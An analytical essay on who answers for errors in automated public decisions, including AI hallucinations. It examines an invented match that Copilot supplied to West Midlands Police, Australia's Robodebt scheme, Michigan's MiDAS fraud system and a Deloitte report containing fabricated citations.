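A tribunal cannot hold a model to account, but this leaves a gap in accountability only if no person can explain the decision. A tribunal cannot hold a filing cabinet to account either, and nobody thinks that a lost file leaves such a gap.

Thompson called the difficulty of finding that person "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for it. He rejected the two usual solutions. Holding the person at the top responsible for everything is simple, but she may have had little to do with the decision. Holding the whole group responsible treats someone who objected the same as someone who caused the harm. He preferred to ask what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses that contribution.

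In Ms Moran's office, the caseworker did not open the therapist's report, and the senior official signed after a glance. A manager set the caseload, and someone bought the summarising tool without testing it for omissions. Each can explain their own part, but a person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. The manager's part in the refusal does not make the senior official's any smaller.

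A strict gap therefore arises only in unusual cases. An office might test its tool well and give reviewers enough time, yet a careful reviewer could still miss an error, as careful reviewers sometimes do. The head of the office can still explain the arrangement to a tribunal, which can judge it and order a new decision, but nobody deserves punishment. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called this lack of someone to blame a "retribution gap".

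The opposite failure, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, may be more common. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the system and those who built it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but Elish argued that years of automation had also given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

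The officer who approves 60 claims an hour could easily become a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for errors he had little control over, because his name is beside every approval. In real cases, it is therefore worth asking whether the people with control avoided questioning and whether someone without control took the blame.

### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any away fans. West Midlands Police had recommended excluding them, and Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, the police and others advise on event safety, had adopted the recommendation. A police report to the group mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. The false reference came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web.

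*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) reconstructs the events from about 200 documents and 20 interviews. It is a letter to the Home Secretary from Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, adds what the police told Parliament. The "gold" commander was in overall charge of the operation and the "silver" commander planned it.

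| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1 October 2025 | The police speak to Dutch officers about disorder when Maccabi Tel Aviv played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. Nobody records the call, and the officer who took notes later disposes of them |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the advisory group orally, without material inaccuracy |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the fans |
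| 10 October | The gold commander replies with a letter that contains inaccurate statements about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The police brief the group orally again, without repeating those statements. The group confirms its advice to give away fans no tickets |
| 24 October | The group considers a written police report that repeats the letter's errors and adds others, including the invented match |
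| 1 December | Chief Constable Craig Guildford tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
| 12 January | He writes to correct this and confirms that it came from Copilot |
| 14 January | Cooke sends his letter, and the Home Secretary says she has lost confidence in Guildford |
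| 16 January | Guildford retires |

The invented match could not have caused the advice of 16 October, because the police did not report it to the group until 24 October. There had been strong public criticism of the ban, and the group's chair wanted the police report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the false statement could have helped to keep the ban in place. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), said the report had "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans, but that can be true only of the decision to keep the ban.

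AI may also have played a part earlier. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. The committee, which had seen confidential evidence, does not identify which statements, and Cooke's letter links only the invented match to Copilot. If the committee is right, information from an AI search reached the group's chair six days before the group confirmed its advice. Cooke thought the errors in the 10 October letter would in any case have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

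### What the inspector blamed

The match is the most famous of the eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed, but others were more damaging to the fans. The report claimed that hundreds of them had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said that 5,000 officers had policed the Amsterdam match. Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200, and Guildford later told MPs that the force's figure was a "professional assumption".

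Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment of the fans and how strongly it argued for the ban. He also found that some material in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. The force had not properly validated all the material it relied on, and it was already failing to check statements from people when it received a false one from Copilot.

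So the officers could have known that these claims were wrong. A list of past fixtures would have shown that the match was invented, and the force had assessed official Dutch reports that contradicted several of the other claims.

The errors do not prove the ban was wrong. The police had intelligence in September that some local people were talking about arming themselves before the match, and Cooke accepted that the risk was high. The Home Affairs Committee agreed, but found that the force's view of events in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" between planning for away fans and excluding them. With an accurate account of those events, the police might have recommended something else.

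### Who explained, and who decided

Guildford gave MPs a false explanation twice. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead them, because nobody had told him about the unauthorised use of Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But other people in the force knew by then, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

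His case shows a weakness in making the most senior person explain. He spoke for the whole force but had not obtained the facts from whoever ran the search. The inspectors learned what had happened by interviewing someone more junior, who told them that the match was "an AI hallucination".

Birmingham City Council, which issues the ground's safety certificate, was ultimately responsible for the decision, and the police had not formally made it. The local police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, told MPs in November that the advisory group was accountable and that this was not a police decision. Cooke, however, thought the police had argued so emphatically that the group's members had little or no choice. The MPs blamed the group as well, for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards.

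The council could say it had relied on expert advice, and the police could say they had only advised. This is the accountability gap argument with a police force in place of the model. It failed for the reason Thompson gives. The investigators asked what each body had contributed instead of looking for a single author of the decision.

### The consequences in Birmingham

Several people and bodies scrutinised Guildford, the chief constable, but most could not act on what they found. MPs could question him and publish criticism. Cooke could judge the force but stressed that he was not investigating the conduct of individual officers. The Independent's *UK government urges police official to quit over ban* reports that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, held Guildford ultimately responsible for the force's failure but no longer had the power to dismiss him. Commissioners now have that power.

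The West Midlands commissioner, Simon Foster, did not use it. When Guildford retired on a Friday, Foster said he had acted with honour, and the following Monday Foster referred him to the IOPC, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. Guildford was entitled to a full pension after 32 years' service, Storey reported for LBC in *Police chief referred to watchdog days after retiring over Maccabi ban scandal*. He also left with almost £60,000, according to Wood (2026) in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*.

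His retirement did not end the conduct investigation. On 26 August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating five people:

- Guildford, for possibly failing to ensure that the report of 24 October received enough scrutiny;
- a senior officer who played a lead role in compiling it, for alleged inaccuracy and lack of impartiality;
- a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings;
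- two other senior officers, over their oversight of the operation and of the report.

The allegations against Guildford, the staff member and the officer who compiled the report could amount to gross misconduct. The IOPC stressed that an investigation does not mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

The staff member is the obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone. He or she may well have been wrong to use an unauthorised tool and stay silent about the result. But a commander sent the letter of 10 October, and the later report escaped proper validation because several people failed. The investigation has not fitted Elish's pattern so far, because the other four people under investigation are all senior officers or, in Guildford's case, a former one. It would begin to fit if the staff member were the only one to face a hearing.

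The final inspection report followed in September. Most of its 37 recommendations concern the safety of public events. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate also wants chief constables to introduce robust quality checks on intelligence prepared with AI. It says members of advisory groups should declare their use of AI and have a person verify the material. The force says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work. A ban alone would have made little difference in October 2025, because nobody had authorised the use of Copilot, but a quality check would have caught the invented match whatever its source.

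The excluded fans seem to have received very little. The force said it was "extremely sorry" for the impact on individuals and communities (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). The acting chief constable also apologised to members of the local Jewish community, whom the police had not consulted directly before the ban.

### Robodebt: a method anyone could explain

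Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which did not use AI, compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual tax records. It divided each person's annual income evenly across the year and treated the difference as a debt unless the person could prove otherwise. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had rightly claimed benefits.

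The error in this calculation was easy to see, and officials could have explained it without having to interpret an opaque model. The government nevertheless defended the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. He approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of refunds. On the evidence he had, he thought the scheme was more likely a blunder than a deliberate wrong.

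It took a royal commission, with the power to demand documents, to find out what officials had known. It reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The recipients' lawyers used its findings to challenge the earlier settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original sum.

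Consequences for individuals came later and were smaller. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times in all. It could penalize only those who still worked for the government.

The royal commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. The inspector who oversees that body then found that its commissioner had committed "officer misconduct", a term that covers honest mistakes of law or fact. He had declared a conflict of interest over one of the six but had not fully removed himself from the decision. An independent reviewer reconsidered the matter, and the anti-corruption commission opened an investigation in February 2025, ten years after the scheme began.

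### Michigan: wrong with staff and without them

In October 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It compared records from claimants and employers, treated discrepancies as signs of fraud, and could issue a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply to its questions in time. Some claimants never saw the questions because the state had posted them to online accounts they no longer used. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

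The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. Robert Charette reports the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The system with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

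Staff involvement appears to have halved the error rate. But staff did not handle a random sample of cases, so theirs may have been clearer. Even if staff caused the whole reduction, they took part in almost 10,000 false accusations of fraud, so a truthful assurance that a person was involved would have been worth very little to the people accused.

The claimants' clearest success was against the state. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement a few months later. An equal split among the roughly 44,000 people the agency had wrongly accused would have been about $450 each, although not all of them qualified and the agency had also refunded money it had wrongly collected.

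Other claimants sued individual officials and the companies that had helped build and run the system. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to give the officials immunity at that early stage because the right to notice and a hearing was already well established. The ruling let the claim continue but did not decide whether anyone owed damages. It is unclear whether any official or company ever paid them.

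### Deloitte: a refund to the buyer

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte, which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or break other rules. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judge in Amato's case against Robodebt.

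Deloitte issued a corrected version that October and disclosed in it that the firm had used a language model. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, reportedly a little under A$98,000, or about 22 per cent of the price.

This was by far the quickest of these outcomes, probably because it involved only one buyer, one seller and a contract. But Deloitte's refund went to the department, which had published the report without noticing the invented sources, while jobseekers got a corrected report. If an official had relied on the false quotation to uphold a jobseeker's penalty, the jobseeker would have received none of the refund.

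### Comparing the four outcomes

| Case | Who explained | Who judged | Who bore a consequence | What those affected received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Midlands Police | The chief constable, wrongly at first, then a member of the force to the inspectors | The inspector and MPs. The IOPC was still investigating in August 2026 | The chief constable, who retired on a full pension. Five people are under investigation | Apologies |
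| Robodebt | Ministers and officials, before a royal commission | A court, the royal commission and the public service's own watchdog | The government paid. Some serving officials faced penalties | Refunds and A$112 million, with a further A$475 million agreed |
| Michigan | The state agency, in its own review and in court | State and federal courts | The state paid. It is unclear whether officials or vendors did | Refunds and a share of US$20 million |
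| Deloitte | Deloitte, in its corrected report | The department, after an academic found the errors | Deloitte lost part of its fee | A partial refund for the department and a corrected report for jobseekers |

In each of these cases, investigators could identify people who had chosen the method, ignored a warning or passed on a claim without checking it, so there was no true accountability gap. The delays came from missing records, bodies without the power to act, and officials who left before anyone reached a conclusion. People outside the organisation also had to press for answers each time, as a newspaper did in Birmingham when it rang the Dutch police.

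### Who can be made to pay

Claimants can rarely get money from an official personally. In England and Australia, they would usually have to prove misfeasance in public office, which means showing that the official knew she was acting unlawfully and would probably cause harm, or was reckless about both. An official misled by a plausible summary does not meet that test. In the United States, officials are generally immune unless they violated a clearly established right. When an official does lose, the employer often pays the damages.

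Officials therefore face personal consequences mostly through their jobs, and those consequences have much less effect once they leave. English police law partly addresses this by allowing gross misconduct hearings after an officer retires. A finding against Guildford could bar him from working for the police again, but it would not reverse his retirement.

Institutions are easier to hold liable, though what a claimant receives depends on the country and the kind of harm. In England, for example, if a court sets aside a decision to refuse a claim, the claimant has no general right to compensation merely because the decision was unlawful.

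Vendors answer mainly to the office that hired them. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. They cover injury and damage to property or data, but not a purely financial loss such as a refused grant. An office's contract should therefore require the vendor to hand over test results, help explain errors to a tribunal, and share the cost of reopening affected cases.

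### Whether it is enough for the institution to pay

For Ms Moran, institutional liability may be enough. She needs the grant, the arrears, an apology and some assurance that the office will look for others in her position. Her caseworker cannot provide all of these on her own, and dismissing the caseworker would not improve the next summary.

Fear of punishment can also make errors harder to find. Airlines promise not to punish pilots who report honest mistakes, because an airline can't fix a problem that pilots hide. It is not publicly known why staff at West Midlands Police did not tell their chief constable about Copilot sooner, but a threat to sack whoever used it would have been unlikely to encourage them. Elish's work also suggests that an organisation that needs someone to punish will often choose the person who had the least control.

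One argument against relying on institutional liability is that the people responsible for the harm may not pay for it. Taxpayers funded the Robodebt settlements, not the people who designed the scheme. An institution may also find it cheaper to compensate people than to prevent the harm. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 100 claimants a year, ten of them appeal successfully, and each appeal costs the office £4,000. The office pays £40,000, which may be less than the cost of another reviewer, and keeps the grants it owes the other 90. A manager who won't be held personally accountable has little reason to hire the reviewer.

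Reactions to the conduct investigation in Birmingham reflected both views. The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police scandal must not be repeated, warn Jewish leaders* quotes David Toube of the Jewish Leadership Council, who wanted to know why the safeguards had not worked. The Conservative politician Nick Timothy wanted Guildford to repay his payout if the IOPC found against him.

Holding the institution liable seems sufficient when an official had a fair chance of finding an error in review and honestly missed it. But anyone who conceals what happened, disregards a warning such as the legal advice on Robodebt, or sets a workload that makes checking impossible should also face consequences personally. That person is often more senior than the reviewer.

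In Ms Moran's office, this would mean the department pays her arrears and the caseworker keeps her job. The manager who allowed so little time for each file, and whoever bought the tool without testing it for omissions, would have to explain their decisions to someone who could discipline them.
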